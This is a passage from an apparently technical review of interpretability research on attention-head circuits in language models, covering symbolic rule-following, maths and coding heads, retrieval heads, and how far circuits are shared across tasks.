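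In Gemma and Llama, mostly the same heads led the rankings at every number of examples. The score of Gemma's top symbolic induction head, L14H0, rose from 1.40 with one example to 9.02 with ten. In Qwen, however, only one of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, and its score rose from 2.20 to 3.51 with two examples, then fell to 1.67 with ten. Wessel suggests that the work may spread over more heads with more examples.

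Wessel then saved the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. With no examples there is no rule to find, so "accuracy" here is just how often the model follows the rule of the prompt that supplied the patch. The table gives accuracy on ABA, in per cent:

| Model and examples in prompt | No patch | Abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads | Same heads, different tokens | Retrieval heads | All three types | Random heads |
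|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one | 16.5 | 19.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one | 59.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, one | 27.0 | 57.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 1.0 | – | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 2.5 | – | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, none | 0.0 | – | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |

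A prompt without examples has no third token at which to patch the abstraction heads, so "all three types" means only the other two. In Gemma, these are 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of 208 heads. Patching them raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent, while patching random heads had no effect. Given the same two-word prompt, the model followed ABA or ABB depending on where the patch came from.

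However, the prompts that supplied these patches ended with the same two tokens as the prompts that received them. A retrieval head's output contains the answer token, so patching it may simply give the model the answer. Wessel argues that this can't explain the whole effect, because retrieval heads alone raised Gemma's one-example accuracy to only 67 per cent, while all three types raised it to 88 per cent. But retrieval heads alone still produced about 70 per cent of the improvement. Wessel also argues that supplying the answer directly should have raised accuracy to 99 per cent. That isn't convincing, because the rest of the model was still processing a prompt with one example and may have pushed the output towards another token.

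The different-token control is better evidence. The patch came from a prompt with the same rule but no shared tokens, so it could not have contained the answer. Wessel used this control only for the symbolic induction heads. In Llama it worked as well as the matched patch, and in Gemma it achieved 69 per cent of the matched patch's gain with one example. With no examples, it raised Gemma's accuracy to 23 per cent, well above 1 per cent but well below the headline figure of 56. In Qwen it had almost no effect on ABA without examples, though on ABB it raised accuracy from 2.5 to 26.5 per cent.

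Wessel's final experiment, again in Gemma, used function vectors. For each rule, Wessel built a vector from 29 heads on prompts with ten examples, then added it at layer 12 in prompts without examples. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 per cent. Accuracy was lower when Wessel also zeroed the symbolic induction heads (65 per cent) or the retrieval heads (13 per cent). On ABB, the vector alone gave 88.5 per cent. Zeroing the symbolic induction heads made no difference, but zeroing the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 28.5 per cent. A random vector of the same size did not help.

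So the vector can largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token. This fits the proposed order of the stages well. But Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. At its natural strength, it raised accuracy on ABA to only 2 per cent. Wessel also ran no control that zeroed random heads after adding the vector, so some of the drop to 13 per cent may reflect general damage to the model.

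Wessel concludes that the machinery for following the rule exists before the model processes any examples. In one sense this must be true, because examples don't change a model's weights. The informative finding is that the later stages work even when their input comes from something other than the examples.

### How do symbolic heads emerge in training?

*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn abstract patterns from training sequences that follow them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) looked for the conditions that make this happen. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on prompts with one complete example and one unfinished example, again using the ABA and ABB rules.

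The test for an abstract variable averaged the residual stream at the example's third token over many ABA prompts, and separately over many ABB prompts. It then subtracted one average from the residual stream of a new prompt and added the other. The flip rate is the share of answers that then switched to the other rule. A high flip rate means that the model represents the rule in a form that carries over to new tokens, and uses that representation to answer.

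The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it was zero when the model first became accurate, and with 500 or more it was close to 100 per cent. With 100 tokens, it was 5 per cent with two rules but 95 per cent with ten. In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A in training and others only as B. The models were accurate on new prompts of the same kind however many tokens had fixed roles, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to nearly zero when all of them did. With a vocabulary of 100, the models trained with all roles fixed also failed when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles. They had learned which tokens go where, and their high accuracy on ordinary test prompts had hidden this.

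A model trained on a small vocabulary may still learn the rule. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the model had become accurate.

The architecture mattered much less. Removing transformer features that seem suited to symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values, left the flip rate at about 90 to 100 per cent. A plain MLP network, with no attention, reached 100 per cent. This kind of abstraction therefore doesn't require attention heads, although Li and Webb don't know how the MLP network does it.

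Their transformers also reproduced only the first stage of the circuit. Three heads in one layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the model had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, it kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream, and the rule determined which of them later layers moved into position for output. A model can therefore solve this task almost perfectly without the full three-stage circuit. Li and Webb suspect the other heads develop only with a wider range of rules. The prompts also had only one example each, so there was nothing to combine across examples.

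### What can two rules show?

The rules ABA and ABB are limited evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning in language models depends on symbolic mechanisms. In both rules, A is always the first token of an example and B the second, so "the next token is an A" means the same as "copy the first item", and the model needs only one bit of information to choose between the rules. The classifier's 98 per cent accuracy is consistent with either description. Wessel compares the task to a table with three columns and a copy operation, and leaves open whether the findings extend to richer reasoning.

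Having only two rules also limits what patching can find. As Wessel points out, a head that does the same work under both rules gets no score, so the circuit may be missing components that both rules need.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied larger sets of rules, using four-word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on another that shared no words with the first. In their experiments, mainly on Qwen 3, the classifier did best on what the middle layers add to the residual stream. This suggests that those layers represent more than a choice between two rules, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible or whether the model uses the information.

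Other tasks with arbitrary tokens can lead to different mechanisms. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic in which each token's meaning changed from one sequence to the next. The models learned to copy answers from reversed versions of the same sum, to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, and to rule out answers by tracking which elements belong together. The models were nearly perfect at the task, so success with arbitrary symbols doesn't imply that a model uses the circuit Yang and colleagues found.

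The best evidence for a more general circuit comes from two further tasks given to Llama 3.1 70B. The model had to continue letter strings in one, for instance by replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, and complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms in the other. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in the same order on both tasks. On the letter task, which copying alone can't solve, the model seems to retrieve a letter first and then change it in later MLP blocks.

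But the individual heads often differed. Between the ABA/ABB task and the letter task, scores correlated at 0.20 for symbol abstraction heads and at just over 0.40 for the other two types. Wessel found something similar in Gemma, where L14H0 and the top retrieval head led on both tasks but the main abstraction heads changed. The mismatch was greatest between synonyms and antonyms. Their prompts had the same format and often the same words, but their symbolic induction scores correlated at −0.63, so heads that scored high for one relation tended to score low for the other.

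## Can arithmetic, coding or retrieval be traced to a few components?

In the ABA and ABB experiments, the answer is a single token. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, a model usually writes a paragraph of working before it gives the answer, and a coding problem requires writing a whole function.

Patching works poorly on tasks with long answers, such as maths word problems. Few word problems can be paired with a prompt that differs only in whether it requires maths. Once the outputs of two runs differ, the 60th token of one no longer corresponds to the 60th token of the other, so it isn't clear which activations to copy where. A correct solution can also be worded in many ways, so the experimenter has no single token whose score they can track.

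On arithmetic, coding and retrieval benchmarks, researchers mostly use ablation. They switch off some components while the model generates its whole answer, and count how many problems it still gets right. Ablation is easy but less informative than patching, because it doesn't show what the components contributed. A head whose removal lowers the maths score may have done part of the maths, kept track of the question, or supplied something that every later layer depends on.

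### Removing heads in groups

The simplest way to find the heads that matter for maths is to zero each one in turn, which takes 1,024 tests in Llama 3.1 8B. A more careful search, which removes the head whose removal does the most damage and then repeats the search on the rest, takes about 5,120 tests to find five heads. Bair and colleagues save time by removing many heads at once and using compressed sensing, a technique that recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are close to zero.

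Suppose a model has six heads and solves 80 per cent of problems. Each of these four invented runs removes three heads, and together they remove every head twice:

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 40% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 40% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

All four scores fit the explanation that removing D lowers the score by 40 points and removing any other head has no effect. Other explanations fit equally well. For example, removing A and removing F could each lower the score by 40 points, while removing C raises it by 40. The method selects D because it relies on the assumption that few heads matter.

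With $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2n}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the list of accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed, and $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$. $\Phi$ is a table of ones and zeros, with $\Phi_{ij} = 1$ if run $i$ removes head $j$. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects fit the accuracies. The second is the sum of the effects' absolute sizes times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of the estimates to exactly zero. In the example, the absolute sizes sum to 40 if only D matters and to 120 if A, C and F do. This method is called Lasso regression.

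The method also assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up. If B and E could each compensate for the loss of the other, all four runs would score 80 per cent, because no run removes both, and the method would miss them. Bair and colleagues treat interactions like this as noise.

For maths in Llama 3.1 8B, the paper used 100 runs, a tenth of the number needed to test heads one by one. Each run removed about 20 heads and tested the model on 100 GSM8K problems. But the paper first tried several settings and kept the one that found the heads whose removal did the most damage. It recommends starting with nine combinations of settings, which would take 1,800 runs in total, so the real reduction in runs is less than tenfold.

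### What five heads can do

Bair and colleagues then removed the five heads with the largest estimated effects and tested the model on full datasets. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and "general" is the average score on four benchmarks of common sense, reading and knowledge. Changes are in percentage points, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | Change without maths heads | General | MBPP, intact | Change without coding heads | General |
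|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −1.0 ± 0.8 | 58.4 | −11.7 ± 3.8 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | −40.8 ± 6.5 | −1.3 ± 1.2 | 46.2 | −10.4 ± 5.9 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | −22.8 ± 6.9 | −1.0 ± 0.2 | 32.2 | −6.9 ± 1.1 | −1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | −23.3 ± 4.7 | −0.2 ± 0.1 | 36.0 | −36.0 ± 0.0 | −2.2 ± 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | −60.5 ± 4.4 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | 37.6 | −34.9 ± 4.1 | −3.7 ± 2.3 |
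| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | −31.7 ± 9.2 | −0.7 ± 0.2 | 53.6 | −49.0 ± 4.3 | −1.8 ± 0.4 |

Removing five of Qwen 2.5 7B's 784 attention heads lowered its GSM8K score by almost three quarters and its general benchmark scores by about 1 point. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 ± 5.8 points. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the drop doesn't come mainly from using zeros.

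Coding in the Llama models is less concentrated. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.7 points, compared with 1.2 when random heads were removed, but it can still do most of the exercises it could do before. The regression misses some important heads, since the slower search found five whose removal lowered the score by 20.0 points, but that is still only about a third of the intact score. In the Qwen models, removing five heads reduced the coding score to zero or nearly zero. A score of zero is hard to interpret, because a model that can still program but can no longer format its answer would also score zero.

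The list of five heads is also less stable than it appears in the table. With 100 runs, the regression recovered on average only a third of the top five heads from the one-by-one search, and with 300 runs about half. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the effect comes from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13. Removing just these two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points, and the other three heads on the list vary with the method.

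Bair and colleagues tested whether these heads matter for maths in general or only for GSM8K, using Arithmetic, a set of short sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 ± 4.3 points, and removing the heads they found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 ± 3.2. The GSM8K heads of Llama 3.2 3B transferred just as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7, and none of the five heads found with GSM8K are among the five found with Arithmetic.

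### Universal heads and format heads

The losses on general benchmarks are small partly because Bair and colleagues filtered the heads they tested. The regression sometimes picked out universal heads such as L1H29, whose removal damages many tasks, and they excluded these before measuring how specific the rest were. They excluded at most four heads per model, so the high specificity of the remaining heads is still informative. But without the filter, removing the heads that the method selects could cause larger losses on general benchmarks.

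Averages obscure differences between universal heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing L1H31 lowers the Arithmetic score from 85.3 to zero and the score on a test of common sense by 47.8 points, but it lowers the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by only 0.2 points. Removing L0H31 lowers one coding score from 68.3 to zero and the GSM8K score by 9.1 points. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. It may help other heads direct their attention there when nothing else in the text is relevant to them, though Bair and colleagues treat this as a guess.

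Some heads seem to handle a question format rather than a subject. Removing L0H14 from Llama 3.2 3B reduces its MMLU score from 60.4 to 23.7, which is about chance, and has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its GSM8K score falls by only 1.3 points. An experimenter who had tested only the biology questions might have concluded that the head was specific to biology.

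### What do the two maths heads do?

Ablation shows that heads L16H21 and L15H13 matter, but not why. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier patching study, had already found both heads in Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model. It used prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to about 1,000, so every prompt has four tokens and any two prompts line up token by token.

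They ran the model on one sum and patched in one component's output from another, such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ and $r'$ are the two answers, $P$ the probabilities before the patch and $P^*$ those after it, the effect is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

Suppose the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The effect is then ½(4 + 1) = 2.5. Most of this comes from the 0.04 rise, because the formula uses relative changes. Nikankin and colleagues also measured the effect using logits, and the most important components stayed the same.

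With all the MLP blocks left in place, just six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and twenty for multiplication. Faithfulness was between 0.90 and 0.98 when the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages. Three heads belonged to the circuits for all four operations. L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator, and each copies information from there to the final "=".

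The two maths heads deliver the numbers, and other components do the calculation. A simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream at "=" only from layer 16 onwards, and Nikankin and colleagues attribute the calculation to the MLP blocks in those layers. This explains the ablation results, because without L16H21 and L15H13 those blocks don't get the numbers they need. It also helps explain why the maths heads are necessary but not sufficient, as Bair and colleagues found in preliminary experiments. Even a bare sum needs a head to process the operator, and a word problem needs many more to process the text.

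### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues then looked inside the MLP blocks. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) in the second half of the model were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it has a certain last digit, or when the two numbers are equal. For 226 − 68, several neurons with different rules each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and these increases add up, though no single neuron computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and contrast it with both memorised answers and an algorithm such as column subtraction.

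Of the important neurons, 91 per cent were classed as heuristics of some kind. The test was a bit generous, since a neuron qualified if any one of a long list of patterns fitted at least 60 per cent of the sums that activated it most. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy more on sums that fit the rule than on sums that don't. On the sums that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, as one would expect if several other rules also support each answer.

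The model's mistakes were harder to explain. If anything, more neurons matched the sums it got wrong than the sums it got right, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The explanation also covers only sums with short numbers, and a model that splits numbers into single digits may well calculate differently.

### Moving a question from one prompt to another

Copying a number to the position where the model uses it is a simple kind of retrieval from the prompt. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied retrieval more generally with 15 sets of prompts, including questions about stories, translation and code. Each prompt contains a context and a request. Variengien and Winsor patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time.

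Say the first prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The model runs on the second prompt, but gets its residual stream at the last token from the first. In Pythia 2.8B, the result depends on the layer:

- Before layer 13, the patch makes no difference and the model answers "Bob".
- After layer 27, the patch carries over the finished answer, "Valencia".
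- At layers 15 and 16, the model answers "Paris".

"Paris" answers the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story, and is not the correct answer to either prompt. At that depth, the last position must therefore hold the request but not yet the answer, and later layers use the request to search whatever context is in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor call this intervention request-patching. It also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector seems to represent what the question means.

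The experiments covered 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, testing each model only on tasks it could do reliably. The method worked in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. The clearest exception was a simple induction task in large models.

This is some of the broadest evidence in the literature that an ability has a location, but the location is a range of layers. Variengien and Winsor looked for a fixed set of components that carries out the search in Pythia 2.8B and did not find one. Some heads helped retrieve a particular city, such as Cusco, but contributed little for other cities. They examined only one model and one task this closely, so other models may use a more consistent set of components.

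### Long-context retrieval heads

Another line of work does name heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter hides an unrelated sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. A head "copies" a token if it gives its highest attention to that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that a head copies:

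$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

Wu and colleagues found that only about 3 to 6 per cent of attention heads scored above 0.1, the cutoff for a long-context retrieval head. The score measures attention, not causal effect, so they also tested what happened when they removed heads. Without the top 50 or so, every model they tested scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, while removing random heads did much less harm. The models without their top retrieval heads still wrote fluently but made up the missing facts.

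The list of heads depends heavily on the score. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argued that a score for literal copying misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it. They measured how much attention a head pays from the words of a question $q$ to the passage $d$ that answers it:

$$\text{query score} = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} a_{i,j}$$

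where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Removing the new 32 almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test, and removing the old 32 did much less damage. This is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found the new heads with 70 questions about long chat histories, while the old ones came from the needle test itself. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention to improve answers about long texts, builds on the newer heads.

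The active heads also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the heads that copied each token of the needle. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads took part at some point. Removing the heads active for each token ruined retrieval, and did far more damage than removing the same number from a fixed list. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since they picked the active heads after seeing which ones had just attended to the right token.

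The overlap figures that Lin and colleagues report suggest that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different handful of heads for each token, drawn from a fairly stable pool of about 100. They conclude instead that a fixed list, even a longer one, mostly fails to cover the active heads. They measure overlap by dividing the number of heads that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.35 for the top 20 heads on the fixed list and fell to 0.12 for the top 100. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't be much above 0.13 even if the list includes all 13. An overlap of 0.12 means that the list included at least 12 of them on average.

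Finding the heads that retrieve doesn't show which parts of a model have to change for retrieval to improve. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained small models on short texts and then on very long ones. Most of the retrieval heads were already present before the training on long texts. In some models, they froze the main weight matrices of every attention head during the second stage. Those with few, wide heads still improved by 7.4 points on a long-context benchmark, and unfreezing the matrices added only 2.3 points. Most of their improvement must have come from other parts, such as the MLP blocks. Models of the same size with many narrow heads improved only when the matrices could change.

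### Are the maths heads really retrieval heads?

To solve a word problem step by step, a model has to repeatedly retrieve information from the question and its own working. Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads from Mistral 7B lowered its scores on benchmarks including GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning, but had little effect when it answered directly. A low maths score after an ablation could therefore mean that the model failed to retrieve the numbers it needed.

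Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two. The reduced model still scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Head L16H22 collects information about each answer option at the line break after it, and L17H24 picks out the option whose letter the model should give. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25 per cent, which is chance. The full model has backups for these heads. Removing L17H24 from it lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 62 per cent on a task that required looking up a value in a list of 20 pairs.

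Bick and colleagues then removed 20 such heads from the full model. Scores fell from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 68.1 to 38.1 on MMLU, while the average on benchmarks that need little retrieval fell only from 68.5 to 64.8. The drop also depended on the question format. On one set of science questions, the same ablation lowered the score by 35 points in a chat format and by less than 8 in the usual multiple-choice format.

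Removing the maths heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its MMLU score by only half a point, which suggests that they are not general retrieval heads. L16H21 and L15H13 do retrieve the numbers for a sum, but they seem to be much more specialised than the heads that find an answer option. The division between the two groups isn't complete, however, because L17H24 is also one of the 20 heads in the multiplication circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

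## Do different tasks use different circuits?

L17H24 is on the lists of both retrieval heads and multiplication heads. This may be because the tasks share part of an algorithm, since both involve fetching something from earlier in the prompt. Or the head may do something that nearly every task needs, as L1H29 seems to, in which case the overlap doesn't show how the model does either task.

Counting shared components can't distinguish between these explanations. If two tasks share an algorithm, their circuits should overlap more with each other than with the circuit for an unrelated task, and the shared components should perform the same function in both. If the circuits share only general-purpose components, removing those components should impair performance on all tasks.

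### The case for shared algorithms

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the IOI circuit with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The model reads, for instance, that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small is bad at this task, so they used GPT-2 medium. They first repeated the IOI analysis on that model and found much the same circuit as in GPT-2 small.

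Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belonged to both. In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has occurred twice and late mover heads copy a word to the output. The steps in between differ. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads collect the name of the object named in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

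The 78 per cent figure uses the same measure of overlap that Lin and colleagues used for retrieval heads, as do most later studies. This measure is stricter than it may seem, because it divides the number of shared components by the number of distinct components across both circuits. Two circuits of ten components that share five overlap by 5/15, or 0.33.

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task partly because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI, so one shouldn't expect an overlap of 0.78 between two arbitrary tasks. They also traced circuits for two less similar tasks. Of the 18 components that help the model name a year later than a given one, four were in the colour circuit and three in the IOI circuit. Of the 16 that help it name a country's capital, four were in both circuits, and all four were mover heads. By the measure above, each of these overlaps is about 0.1 or less.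 One would expect this pattern if IOI and the colour task share an algorithm.

Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to improve GPT-2 medium's performance on the colour task, where its accuracy was only 49.6 per cent. Its mistakes were always one of the other two colours on the table, which suggested that the inhibition heads weren't working properly. The researchers forced these three heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The rise alone isn't surprising, because they used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the connection between inhibition heads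 and mover heads works on both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it well on the colour task.

The overlap seems to shrink in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task, and the two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on the colour task, though they were not in its top ten, so comparing short lists can miss heads that do the same job in both tasks.

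Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked at three tasks that are much closer to each other: continuing a sequence of digits, number words or months. They hid the sequences in short sentences about, for example, the months in which people were born. For each task they removed components from GPT-2 small one at a time, as long as the rest kept at least 80 per cent of the logit difference. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives the share of the full model's logit difference that each circuit kept:

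| Circuit | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The last row is a useful control because this version of the IOI circuit includes all of the model's MLP blocks as well as 26 heads. Those MLP blocks are not enough to continue a sequence, so the three sequence circuits must share something more specific than general-purpose components.

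The circuits share head 9.1, among other components. This head attends to the last item of the sequence and promotes the next one. Given a number from 1 to 97, the next number was among the head's top five outputs 87 per cent of the time. It doesn't output months, but given "August" it promotes "eighth" and "ninth", which suggests that it treats months as positions in an order. Head 0.1 is also in all three circuits, as well as in the IOI circuit. Lan and colleagues think it merely detects repetition, which is common in their sentence templates. Circuits can therefore share a head because the tasks use the same ability or because their prompts have similar features.

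Lan and colleagues' results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. In Llama 2 7B, they zeroed all the heads in one sequence circuit, about 80 to 90 of 1,024. The model then failed on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit sums, compared with 20 to 33 per cent when they zeroed 100 random heads. They take this to suggest that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But a set of 80 heads could easily include universal heads, so one would also need to know how the ablation affects tasks unrelated to numbers. When they removed only the three most important heads, the model failed on 37 per cent of questions about which month comes a given number of months later, compared with 13 per cent for three random heads. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

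In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a model with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing and repeating them. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of individual activations that preserved the model's output. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90 per cent accuracy, but the copying circuit scored zero on repeating, even though repeating a string is just copying it twice. They also report that combining two circuits with set operations can produce a subnetwork for a task that neither circuit was found on. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn reusable parts, but the model was trained only on string operations, so they had no unrelated task to compare with.

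### Do grammar and reasoning use separate circuits?

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a network of regions that responds to grammar and word meaning but not to maths, code or reasoning. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether language models have a similar division. They chose five tasks about the form of language, including subject-verb agreement and the plurals of made-up words, and five that require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation, including IOI, coloured objects and capital cities. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for each task.

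Circuits for different tasks overlapped little in nearly all cases. The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammatical tasks, 0.11 between two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between one of each. If the models had a language network, circuits for the grammatical tasks would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest. The exceptions to the low overlap were tasks that resemble each other. Naming a country's capital and naming the country for a given capital overlapped by 0.43. IOI, coloured objects and a task about which box contains which object overlapped by 0.27 on average, which agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium.

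Every circuit also contained every MLP block, and most of the edges shared by all the circuits ran between MLP blocks, through the whole depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. When they removed it from the comparison, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. So the extra overlap between similar tasks doesn't come from the backbone, since every circuit contains it.

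Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between grammatical tasks and 0.14 between non-grammatical tasks. Across the two groups, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the grammatical tasks formed their own cluster, more clearly for circuits of whole components or neurons than for circuits of edges. They argue that this test is more meaningful than overlap because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. But at a faithfulness of 0.11, a circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only a ninth of the model's performance on another. These models seem to use partly shared circuits for grammatical tasks, rather than a single circuit for grammar.

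### Stable circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani object that researchers such as Merullo, Lan and Mondorf interpret shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. This is a little harsh on Merullo and Lan, who both had controls from less similar tasks. But Li and Subramani were the first to test systematically whether every task needs the same components, on the five models and six tasks they had used to measure consistency. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not", IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

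They call their measure of consistency reuse. With $C_i$ as the circuit for prompt $i$, and the task's circuit $S$ as everything that appears in at least half of the $C_i$, it is

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Their measure of specificity is the specificity gap. With $\Delta_A^B$ as the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove the circuit for task $B$, it is

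$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 90 points, while removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 60 points on average. The gap is then 30 points.

Li and Subramani found the circuits with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), another gradient-based estimate. RelP changes how the gradient passes through the model's nonlinear steps to make the estimate more accurate. These are the results over all models and tasks. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a random set is removed, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

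| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

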